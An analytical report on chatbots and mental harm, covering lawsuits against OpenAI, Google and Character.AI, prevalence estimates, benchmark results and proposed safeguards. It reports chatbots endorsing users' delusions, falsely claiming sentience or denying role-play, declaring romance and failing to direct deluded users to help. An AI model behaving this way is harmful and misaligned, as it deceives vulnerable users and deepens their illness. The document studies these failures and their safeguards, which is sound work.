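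Allan Brooks, who thought he had discovered a mathematical formula, asked ChatGPT whether it was only role-playing. According to the complaint that Florida's Attorney General (2026) filed against OpenAI, it answered, "No, I'm not role-playing—and you're not hallucinating this." The New York Times published its account of Brooks's case on 8 August 2025. According to his family's complaint, Gavalas asked Gemini much the same question later that month and got much the same answer. Google could have tested Gemini with Brooks's question after the article appeared, though it could hardly have redesigned Gemini in that time.

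In December 2025, state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Character.AI, Chai, Luka, Google, OpenAI and others about what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They used "delusional" for outputs that are false or misleading, including any that make the chatbot seem human, rather than for outputs that express a user's delusion. They listed deaths, hospital admissions for psychosis and other incidents, and asked for safety tests before release. The letter relied largely on press reports, so it added little scientific evidence, but it shows that every company it was sent to had been warned before 2026. It came two months after Gavalas's death, too late to serve as a warning in his case.

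### OpenAI's count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of trouble in a given week. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Multiplying the two gives the numbers of people in the table.

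| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows cannot be added together because some users appear in more than one. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users as of September 2026. If the shares had stayed the same, at least 700,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at least 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning. These estimates are rough because the models and users have changed since the shares were measured, and OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

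These figures count people who showed signs of illness while using ChatGPT, and don't measure whether it harmed or helped them. They include some people who were well, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and they still leave out some who were ill.

The figures are not obviously higher than expected for the general population. OpenAI's 0.07% is about a sixth of the share of people who have a psychotic disorder at any given time. But many of those people have few symptoms in a given week or don't mention them to a chatbot, and OpenAI's figure also includes mania.

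For suicide, the comparison depends on how long the danger lasts. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, 1.4% of adults reported making a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them was in danger for one week, about 0.03% of adults would have been in danger in any given week. If the danger lasted six weeks, the share would be about 0.16%, close to OpenAI's figure. These numbers can't establish whether ChatGPT attracts people in crisis or produces such crises, though a rate well above the general population's might have suggested one or the other.

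Vulnerable people use OpenAI's product in very large numbers, and the company could have roughly estimated how many from public health statistics years earlier.

### What tests before release could have shown

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four Character.AI characters in March 2025: a possessive demon, the Joker, a sadistic villain called Sukuna, and a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov. Each had more than five million recorded interactions. GPT-4o played the users, working from profiles of three patients each with depression, delusions and psychosis. Each simulated patient had eight ten-round conversations with every character in each of two conversation styles, for a total of 576 conversations. The simulated patient filled in a standard psychiatric questionnaire before and after each conversation.

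Depression scores rose in 34% of the conversations in one style and 45% in the other. For psychosis the figures were 48% and 40%, and for delusions 92% and 95%. The researchers counted any rise, even a single point, as a deterioration, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. A rise of five points on the 27-point depression scale matters clinically. For the three characters with published figures, that happened in at most 8% of conversations, except with Volkov in one style, where it happened in 29%.

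The study did not compare the characters with an ordinary assistant, or test patients who took the questionnaire twice without a conversation in between. Some of the rise may therefore come from how GPT-4o fills in forms. The depression questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, so ten exchanges should hardly change a real person's answers. Another program steered the conversations towards sensitive subjects, and all four characters were already menacing. The paper also gives two different starting rates for Volkov in the same style, 29.2% and 9.4%, without explaining the difference. A company cannot use these results to estimate how many customers its characters will harm.

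Such a test could still show a company which personas to examine. Volkov worsened depression scores in every conversation in one style but in only a third of those in the other, while the Joker's rate was 25% in both. A company that saw this difference could have asked a psychiatrist to read Volkov's transcripts. Character.AI could have tested its personas without Qiu and colleagues' software or GPT-4o, which came out after Setzer's death, by paying a few psychiatric nurses to play patients for a week.

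*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of six models acting as ordinary assistants. Another model played users in growing distress, with two versions of each user, one with a delusion and one without. When the user had a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed it in fewer than 5% of their replies, Llama 3.3 70B in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%. The users were still simulated, but the matched pairs show that the delusion caused the difference in replies between the two versions. A company could therefore find this fault before release and compare its model with others.

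In October 2025, OpenAI tested the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems. The model met the company's standards in only 27% of them, while a retrained version met them in 92%. On a similar set about suicide and self-harm, the August version had already scored 77%. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built the new mental health tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the comparison is rough. But OpenAI had long included suicide in its standard safety tests, and it added psychosis and emotional reliance only that October, more than two years after Østergaard's editorial and fourteen months after its own remarks on emotional reliance.

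### What the attorneys general allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Its complaint alleges that they knew ChatGPT was dangerous and ignored the danger. The main example is GPT-4o, whose launch OpenAI allegedly moved up to come a day before a Google product's in May 2024. According to the complaint, OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week, and Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

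If this is true, OpenAI was careless, but that does not mean it knew about delusions. Florida itself says the team whose testing was "squeezed" was assessing catastrophic risks, and the complaint's examples of Altman's fears include engineered pathogens and computer hacking. More weeks of those tests would probably not have revealed what ChatGPT told a man who thought he was being followed. OpenAI would also have needed different tests. The complaint that Tech Justice Law (2025) filed for Brooks has the same weakness, because it calls his delusions the "foreseeable consequence" of curtailed testing.

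According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, most of roughly a dozen private lawsuits make the more direct allegation that people inside OpenAI warned before the launch that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. Documents showing such warnings would be much better evidence than a rushed schedule.

Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the states call these harms foreseeable and accuse the company of misleading the public about its safety testing. The states also cite whistleblowers who had raised safety concerns, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix,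 2026). The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not the result of eight independent investigations.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack, and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It added that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or getting things done (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The average is a poor guide to the few who talk to it for hours. The protections count in OpenAI's favour now, but the version for teenagers dates only from August 2026, so it has no bearing on what the company could have known in 2024.

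Some allegations concern danger involving a particular user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California woman's lawsuit over a stalker whom OpenAI allegedly knew to be dangerous. Her complaint alleges that the company's safety systems deactivated his account and that employees then restored it. If so, OpenAI noticed the danger and misjudged it. In the case over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines, trusted people and other help more than 100 times. Those referrals are evidence of effort, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger, as Google's systems allegedly did when they raised 38 flags about Gavalas.

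A chatbot that detects danger may still fail to respond to it. The models that Aquilina and colleagues tested detected distress about equally often whether or not the user was deluded, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct a deluded user to help. Human reviewers are not an easy substitute. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

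### Hindsight, rarity and uncertain science

Anyone looking back from 2026 will notice the warnings that came true and forget the rest. In 2023 people were also warning that chatbots would spread disinformation, ruin schools and end the human race, and a speculative editorial in a psychiatric journal did not stand out. This is a fair defence for OpenAI or Google in that year, but a poor one for companies that sold companion chatbots, because Chail and the Belgian man had been using that kind of product. Hindsight also doesn't account for what companies did at the time. They had evidently foreseen suicidal users, since Chai had a crisis message and OpenAI had long-standing tests on suicide.

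Companies also point out that such cases are rare. OpenAI calls conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare", which is true as a share of all conversations. But rarity mostly affects how much a company should spend on prevention. Few of a bakery's customers are allergic to peanuts, but the baker can still foresee that peanuts could harm those who are. A harm that affected one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users would have affected 800 people a week in October 2025.

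There is a catch, though. With a billion users, almost anything will happen to somebody, and if every such event counts as foreseeable, the word means nothing. The answer is to ask for a predictable kind of harm, and then a lot depends on how one describes the kind. Nobody could have predicted that a man would go to a storage centre in Florida to collect a robot body for his wife. That a character would go along with a deluded user's plan, and that he might act on it, was predictable from Chail's messages. (Courts have their own ways of drawing this line.)

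Scientific uncertainty is the best of the three defences, but it is only a partial one. It is still unclear whether chatbots cause psychosis or only worsen it, and in 2023 nobody could say whether lifelikeness, flattery or the story itself did the damage, so a company could reasonably have been unsure what to change. Even so, it could have seen without answering these questions that a character shouldn't call an assassination plan wise.

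The uncertainty also creates a problem for some plaintiffs. Brooks stresses in his complaint that he had no earlier mental illness, and Tech Justice Law (2026) makes the same point about a 15-year-old whose family sued in October. The lack of earlier illness makes it easier to blame the chatbot, but it also means the harm was harder to foresee from the early warnings, since Østergaard wrote about people already prone to psychosis. The case for foreseeability is strongest for users whose messages already showed illness or distress.

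On the public evidence, the makers of companion apps had good reason by the autumn of 2023 to test how their characters responded to psychotic and suicidal users. For the makers of general assistants, the reason to test for delusions became hard to ignore between April and August 2025. The companies may have known more than the public record shows, or known it earlier. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI's internal policies for its models and its documents on user engagement. Those records may show what OpenAI's staff expected.

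## Whether the danger can be removed without removing the immersion

Chatbot makers and researchers have proposed many safeguards, from a character that drops its role when a user seems to be in danger to a ban on role-play for a whole age group. Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards on people who were ill. The best measurements are of how models reply when a conversation is already going wrong.

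### How models reply to users in trouble

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from the chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues had collected. It uses 589 conversation excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, from 18 of the participants. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages, including the original chatbot's replies, and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether that reply showed any of 16 behaviours. For 10 of the 16 models, the table gives the percentage of replies that showed each of four behaviours. A high figure is bad in the first three columns and good in the last.

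| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
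| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 33.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Some newer models do better. GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed a delusion, whereas GPT-4o did so in more than a third of its replies. But GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions more often than its predecessor, which did so in 47.7% of replies. The small Qwen model seldom endorsed delusions but also almost never discouraged self-harm, so the rate of endorsing delusions is not enough to judge a model's safety.

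The percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating everyday risk. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but it did much better when the researchers ran it again. This is partly because they had picked stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look like an improvement. The test also leaves out the real product's memory and hidden instructions. If those made the original replies worse, today's products may behave worse than the models did in the test. All 16 models now have newer rivals that the study did not cover.

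In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina and colleagues built 30 simulated users from 40 reported cases, each with a deluded and a non-deluded version, and ran 4,200 conversations of 16 turns. In the last four turns, the users spoke of harming themselves or others. OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, directed users to help at least once during those turns in 66% of conversations with non-deluded users and 22% of those with deluded users. For Qwen3 30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B intervened more often when the user was deluded, so this failure is not inevitable in language models.

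Neither study tested role-play itself. The models answered as ordinary assistants, with no assigned character. But in the reasoning it wrote before replying in DelusionEval, the larger Qwen model often justified a reply by classifying the conversation as creative writing or role-play. In one case, it rejected sentience as a scientific claim but accepted that, within the story, the user's love made it alive.

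The closest evidence on characters comes from tests of live products. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) compared 15 companion apps with 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager in three emergencies: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was which.

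| Share of conversations | Companion apps | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Reply was appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Reply was empathetic | 42% | 93% |
| Chatbot recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Chatbot named a specific place to get it | 11% | 73% |

The second row is the surprising one, since companion apps sell warmth. The study ran one conversation per chatbot and emergency, so it is weak evidence about any single product, but the gap between the two groups is far too wide to be due to chance.

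A larger test a year later found a similar gap, except for one general assistant. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations in which a model played users who were thinking about suicide or planning it. The companion products were Replika and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a bullying cheerleader and a therapist). They averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per 20-turn conversation, against 5.0 for four general assistants. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, but Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, which put it among the companion products even though it wasn't playing a character. As in the earlier test, a model judged the conversations. Six experts checked the definitions it used but not its verdicts.

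Companion apps differ from assistants in their models and policies as well as in their characters. Only 7 of the 15 companion apps Brewster and colleagues studied had a published policy on self-harm, while all 10 assistants did. The comparisons therefore cannot show how much of the gap is due to role-play, and Grok's result suggests a chatbot can do badly without role-play.

### Breaking character

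Training or a separate monitoring program can make a chatbot leave its role when a user seems to be in danger. Players of live action role-playing games, who act out their characters in person, have long had similar safety rules for "bleed", their term for the way a character's feelings can spill over into their own. *"YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!" Affirmative Narration as Interactional Strategy* (2026) notes that stories told with chatbots still lack such conventions.

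*RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether chatbots keep to their roles, includes a sample character with such a rule. The character, an undead king, must treat the story's world as real but de-escalate at once if the player types the safeword "lantern", asks to stop or shows real distress. Ordinary players lose almost nothing, because the story continues unless one of these things happens.

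Only people who know they are playing will use a safeword, and a man who thinks agents are parked outside does not believe he is in a game. The same specification also has the king turn questions about the game into questions within the story. If a user sincerely asked whether all this was only role-play, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly asked Gemini, a king following that rule would answer in character, unless the model took the user's doubt as a sign of distress. It would be safer to have every character answer that one question truthfully. This would annoy some of the players who asked it, but would not affect anyone else.

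When users don't ask, the chatbot has to act first. Aquilina and colleagues tested several instructions on the four open models in their study. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying made it refer people to help more often, but did not stop it from confirming delusions. A fixed safety instruction had much the same effect. Confirmation fell significantly only when the model first assessed whether the user was deluded and then wrote itself a recommendation for the reply. Even then, users with delusions received fewer interventions than users without them.

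According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research, chatbots have become much better at answering young people who state plainly that they want to die. *TherapyProbe* (2026) found that chatbots still miss indirect remarks, such as a user wondering whether anyone would notice if they disappeared. It recommends adding up signals over many turns and lowering the threshold for users whose history is worrying.

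What the chatbot does after breaking character also matters. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that refusals and crisis referrals may protect developers while failing to meet a teenager's immediate needs, and they want chatbots to help teenagers reach proper support. A character that gives a hotline number and then resumes the romance neither meets those needs nor helps the user reach support. It has technically broken character, as Gemini reportedly did a dozen times with Gavalas, but it hasn't helped the user leave the story.

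### Reminders that the character is an AI

The easiest safeguard to add is a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, and several laws now require one, but few users mistake a chatbot for a person. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 98% of people who saw no AI label still knew that they had been talking to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of that group also reported having seen a label, which suggests that people pay little attention to labels. These participants were discussing public policy and had no relationship with the chatbot, so the result may not hold for someone who has come to believe that a character is conscious.

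Reminders could also do damage. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them. Telling an isolated person that their only comfort is a machine may make them lonelier. In the worst case, they write, a reminder that the companion cannot be reached in this reality might encourage someone to end their life. They offer this as a possibility, and no study has measured how often it happens.

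Removing the danger without removing the immersion probably depends largely on when users are told that they are talking to an AI. A notice every three hours reaches contented players as well as users in crisis, and it may reach someone in crisis in the middle of a farewell. A truthful answer to a sincere question comes when the user is in doubt and may still be willing to believe it.

### Limits on memory and session length

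DelusionEval provides the best evidence for keeping conversations shorter, although it is indirect. Adding 350 earlier messages before the usual excerpt raised GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories also contained more bad replies to imitate, but after the researchers allowed for that, every 100 extra messages still raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as declarations of love, by about six.

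A company could cap daily messages or start a new conversation after a set number of them. The cap would have to be low, because Gavalas exchanged more than 1,000 messages with Gemini on some days and could have passed 350 by midday. Starting a new conversation also achieves little if the product's memory carries the story into it. In one test, Aquilina and colleagues instructed models to summarise the conversation before each reply, which is roughly how some memory features work. The instruction made models less likely to direct users to help, and also seemed to make them confirm delusions more. The researchers think this may be because the summary repeated the delusion.

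Deleting all memory would be too crude, because it would erase disclosures of suicidal thoughts, which a product most needs to keep. A better design would keep warning signs and gradually forget the plot, but customers want the reverse. People who have spent months building a world with a character would notice the loss at once. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as prompts to take a break and nudges towards sleep. Many of the published cases involve lost sleep, so a nudge at three in the morning is sensible, but Olisaeloka and colleagues report no measurements of its effect.

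### Limits on drift inside the model

Lu and colleagues devised activation capping to keep a model's internal state close to that of its default assistant persona, and in their tests it cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. It works on the model directly, so it doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous message. Their tests for side effects did not measure how well the model could still play a character such as a ghost.

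Removing the danger may well remove the immersion too. The cap stops the model from moving towards the fantastical characters, and in a companion app those characters are the product. The demon and the angel also lay about equally far from the assistant, so a cap strict enough to exclude one would exclude both. A general assistant loses much less, because most people who want help with a spreadsheet do not mind if it plays characters poorly. A company could also apply the cap only after other signs of danger, which would spare most stories but would again require the company to detect those signs.

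### False alarms and human review

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a group that small is hard to detect accurately. At that rate, a service with a million weekly users would have about 700 such users. Even if a detector caught 90% of them, its usefulness would depend almost entirely on how often it wrongly flagged the other users.

| | Wrongly flags 1% of the others | Wrongly flags 0.1% of the others |
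|---|---|---|
| Affected users flagged | 630 | 630 |
| Other users flagged, out of 999,300 | 9,993 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 630 ÷ 10,623, or about 6% | 630 ÷ 1,629, or about 39% |
| False alarms for each right one | About 16 | About 1.6 |

Whether a 6% success rate is good enough depends on what the company does with an alarm. The chatbot could step out of the story and ask how the user has been sleeping and whether they feel safe. If that takes a contented player ten seconds, the 16 false alarms take less than three minutes in total, which is worth it to reach one person who is losing touch with reality. If the company locks the account instead, the one person who really is ill may take the lock as proof of a conspiracy, and the other 16 lose their stories. Some of them also lose something they regard as a relationship, and *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*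 warns that people who lose access to a chatbot they have grown close to may grieve.

The answer to a gentle question also gives the company new evidence. If 60% of the affected users who get the question give a worrying answer, and so do 2% of the others, a second alarm based on those answers would flag 378 affected users and about 200 others, so it would be right about 65% of the time. The company could then justify a stronger step, such as ending that story for good. The second alarm would still miss 252 affected users whom the first one flagged, which is a reason to make the first response helpful in itself.

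Detectors this good may not exist yet. When Aquilina and colleagues had models judge whether a simulated user was deluded, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who weren't deluded, and OLMo 3 7B missed 80% of the messages from deluded users. These were small models judging single messages. Qwen3 30B did better, and a company with millions of real conversations should be able to as well.

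Human reviewers could sort the alarms, but it would take thousands of them. For ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, the weaker detector in the table would raise 8.5 million alarms a week. At five minutes per alarm, a company would need nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers, or about 2,700 with the better detector. It would need far fewer if they reviewed only second alarms, or only users who report actions in the real world. No published measurements support any of this, and nobody has shown that a reviewer can tell from a chat log whether a user is playing along or believes the story. Review would also reduce users' privacy. If people confide in chatbots because no human is listening, some will stop once they learn that a reviewer might read their chats.

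### Closing open-ended role-play to minors

Character.AI took the most drastic step of any large company when it announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), this affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users. The company's explanation, quoted in the same article, mentioned questions about how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company thereby conceded that filtering out bad messages might not be enough, though it did not admit harm.

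The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the planned age checks as soon as the company announced them. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the service's earlier age limits as easy to evade with a false date of birth. The ban also does not protect adults such as Gavalas and Chail.

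Some teenagers felt the loss sharply. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, several described the characters as a source of comfort or help in hard moments, and asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. Many accepted that the company should block sexual material, but objected to the abruptness of a total ban.

The company replaced the chats with Stories, which KnowTechie's *Character.ai trades chatbots for stories in under-18 safety measure* describes as guided fiction like a choose-your-own-adventure book. This safeguard is more interesting than the ban because a reader can still be absorbed in a guided story and care about its characters. Because the format offers choices, a frightened user has far less room to bring in the van outside the flat, and the story is less able to build on it. But users also lose most of the freedom that drew them to the service. Character.AI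 could learn a great deal by comparing how its younger users fared before and after the change, but it has published no such comparison.

### What users would lose

Any judgement about tradeoffs has to include the good these products do. The best-known evidence comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), in which Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

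The thirty people were 3% of the sample, and they were describing their own past. The survey had no comparison group to show what would have happened to them otherwise, and it could not reach anyone who had stopped using the app or had died. But the people who supplied chat logs to the studies of delusion were volunteers too. If their reports of harm count as evidence, the students' reports of help do as well, and a company that closed its service to everyone in distress might cause some deaths while preventing others.

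Research on companion chatbots and loneliness has produced mixed results. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, although the measured effects were short-term. *Tool or Companion?* cites surveys from several countries in which attachment to a chatbot was associated with less loneliness and a sense of support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they used them intensely. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so these surveys cannot establish how the chatbots affect them.

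For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a service modelled on Character.AI and had 102 adults use it for a week, then stop for a week. Participants who started out more depressed, lonely or anxious felt better while chatting, but afterwards their moods fluctuated more and some became more depressed. Either the chats or their sudden end may have caused this. The researchers had no comparison group without access to the characters, and they excluded people with serious mental illness.

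Many of the benefits are smaller and easier to believe. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, includes a user who shared their stories with Character.AI for feedback and another who discovered a liking for role-play. Clinical trials aren't needed to show that people enjoy these activities. If a safeguard spoils that enjoyment for millions, the total loss matters, even if no single user loses very much.

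### A persona under supervision

AVATAR therapy, a psychiatric treatment, uses artificial characters with people who have psychosis. A patient who hears a distressing voice helps to design a face and a voice for it on a computer, and the therapist then plays the character. In *The UK AVATAR 1 and 2 Trials for People with Distressing Voices*, Craig, Garety and colleagues (2022) describe the therapist speaking either as the avatar, through voice-altering software, or as themselves. At first the avatar repeats the sort of thing the voice says, and the patient practises answering back. Later, according to *It Felt Good to Be Able to Say That Out Loud*, the avatar concedes power to the patient.

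Garety, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*, tested this on 345 people in England and Scotland, randomly assigning each to a brief version of six sessions, an extended version of twelve, or usual care alone. The main measure was a 20-point distress scale, on which participants started at nearly 16.

| Difference from usual care | After 16 weeks | After 28 weeks |
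|---|---|---|
| Distress, brief version | 1.05 points lower | 0.62 lower, not significant |
| Distress, extended version | 1.60 points lower | 1.06 lower, not significant |

The benefit was moderate and had become uncertain three months after the treatment ended. The extended version also made the voices less frequent at both points, and it weakened persecutory beliefs, more so at 28 weeks than at 16. The effect on beliefs was only one of many secondary results, but it means that conversations with an invented persecutor left patients less convinced that they were being persecuted. *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life* reports, from questionnaires that patients filled in during their daily routine, that the extended version reduced distress at both points and the brief one did not.

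An independent committee attributed no serious adverse events to the therapy, though it could not rule out a link in six cases. The extended group had more such events than the other two groups, including two deaths, one a suicide, that the committee judged unrelated to the therapy. The researchers think therapists probably heard about more problems in this group because they saw its patients more often. Only 58% of patients completed the extended version, compared with 82% for the brief one.

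The trial is good evidence that immersion in a dialogue with a persona need not worsen psychosis, but it is weak evidence about companion apps because almost all the conditions of use were different. The patients were under the care of specialist teams, and the trial excluded anyone in an acute crisis. Sessions lasted about 65 minutes, including roughly ten minutes of conversation with the avatar. Patients were asked to resist the character, whereas users of companion apps are encouraged to love theirs. Most importantly, the therapist could stop speaking as the avatar at any moment and ask how the patient was. The trial compared the therapy with usual care, so some of the benefit may have come from the therapist's attention alone. The researchers plan to develop avatars that run on AI, which may eventually show how much of the effect remains without a person controlling the character.

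### Is immersion the hazard?

Dohnány and colleagues list role-play and sycophancy among the chatbot behaviours that reinforce companionship and may put people at risk. On the strictest reading, immersion is itself the hazard, so a companion app cannot be made safe while it remains immersive.

Aquilina and colleagues found that the more premises a model had accepted from a deluded simulated user, the less likely it was to direct the user to help later on (a correlation of −0.44). When the user was only distressed, accepting more premises went with slightly more help. The researchers call this accumulated acceptance "narrative debt". Sympathy for the user's feelings did not make the same difference, so a developer could probably keep a character's warmth. But role-play depends on accepting premises, so if narrative debt is the mechanism, the danger would be hard to remove without reducing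 the immersion.

The alternative is that immersion becomes dangerous when it has no reliable way out. AVATAR therapy, the long experience of people who play characters in person, and the fact that most of the known delusions developed without any role-play all support this view. It fits the evidence better, provided that the way out does not depend on the user. The chatbot has to offer it unprompted, because the people who most need it will not look for it, and has to keep it available afterwards.

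Makers of companion apps could therefore remove some of the danger while keeping the immersion. Their characters could answer truthfully when someone asks whether the story is real, ask a gentle question at the first signs of trouble, and end the story permanently if the user's answers or actions confirm the danger. Most customers would rarely notice these safeguards. The apps would still miss people who hide their distress inside the fiction, as Sewell Setzer may have done on his last night. No version of the story is safe for someone already so deluded that they take every warning as part of the plot, and the maker's best course is then to end it. No company has reported a randomised trial of these safeguards.

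General assistants would lose much less if their makers kept role-play short or had the model leave it early. Novelists would be affected most, and they can usually tolerate a chatbot that sometimes asks whether they are all right. The scores of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that a widely useful chatbot can avoid most of the worst replies, at least in ordinary conversation, while Grok's suggest that some makers have not managed it or have not tried. No one has yet tested whether the better models do as well after a month of playing a user's wife.

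## How courts have treated games, stories and chatbots

Courts considered whether a story could be a dangerous product long before anyone sued over a chatbot. In September 1987, a Kentucky boy named Johnny Burnett took his own life. His mother, Sheila Watters, blamed Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players play characters in an adventure that one of them, the Dungeon Master, narrates. Johnny and his friends had played it constantly for years, and she believed it had absorbed him until he lost touch with reality. She sued the publisher, TSR, and lost, first in the trial court and then in the Sixth Circuit in *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990).

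### Two cases from Kentucky

Watters accused TSR of distributing the game to "mentally fragile persons" and of failing to warn that players might lose control of their minds. The appeals judges thought neither accusation should reach a jury.

On the first, they reasoned that a publisher cannot examine the mind of every customer, so the only practical way to keep the game from every fragile person was to stop selling it. They were confident that Kentucky's courts would never let a jury treat merely selling a parlour game as carelessness.

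The second failed for lack of evidence. Kentucky law requires manufacturers to warn of dangers that they know about and their customers do not, and Watters could not show that TSR knew of any. The booklets described a game of "let's pretend" and never mentioned suicide. Her only evidence of danger was one sentence saying that she had since read about it in newspapers and elsewhere. The judges added that if the boy's mother had not foreseen his death, they had no reason to suppose that TSR had.

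The judges also doubted that she could prove causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's fault and the death. They listed exceptions, such as when a jailer fails to protect a prisoner known to be suicidal, or when the person who died was too delirious or insane to understand or resist what he was doing. Nothing suggested that Johnny's case fitted any of these exceptions, and no psychiatrist had given evidence.

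The trial judge had ruled for TSR on free-speech grounds, but the appeals judges deliberately did not decide that question. *Watters* is therefore a negligence ruling, and it was based on very little evidence. A chatbot case may have thousands of pages of messages in evidence.

The same court considered the subject again in *James v. Meow Media, Inc* (2002). In December 1997 Michael Carneal shot three students dead at a high school in Paducah, Kentucky. The students' parents sued companies behind video games, a film and websites he had used. They claimed that games such as Doom had trained him to kill, according to *Dismissal of video game lawsuit upheld on appeal*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The judges held that the companies owed the victims no duty. Judge Danny Boggs thought it "simply too far a leap" from shooting characters on a screen, which millions of people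 do, to shooting people in a classroom, the trade site Highway Games reported.

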